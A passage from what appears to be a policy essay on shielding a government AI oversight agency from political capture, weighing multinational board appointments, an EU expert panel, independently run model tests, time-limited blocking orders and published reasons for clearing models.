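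Brundage and colleagues would protect their proposed oversight body by funding it from several sources and letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. This would make it harder for one government to control the body, but rival governments might paralyse it, and few would let foreign appointees see evidence about weapons. The EU has a partial version. According to Stan, it appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 to a panel that can alert its AI Office to dangerous models.

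Limiting the blocking power itself would help more. The law could allow a blocking order only after a model failed a test that the agency had neither designed nor run, and the order could lapse after two weeks unless a court upheld it. An agency that wanted to punish a company would then have to contradict an evaluator it hadn't chosen. The protection is weaker than the table above suggests, because the agency, the legislature and the review commission all belong to the same state, and a party that controlled all three could change the law.

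None of these limits would stop a government from favouring a company by leaving its dangerous model alone. To prevent that, the agency would also have to publish its reasons for clearing a model, and outsiders would need the right to appeal the decision.
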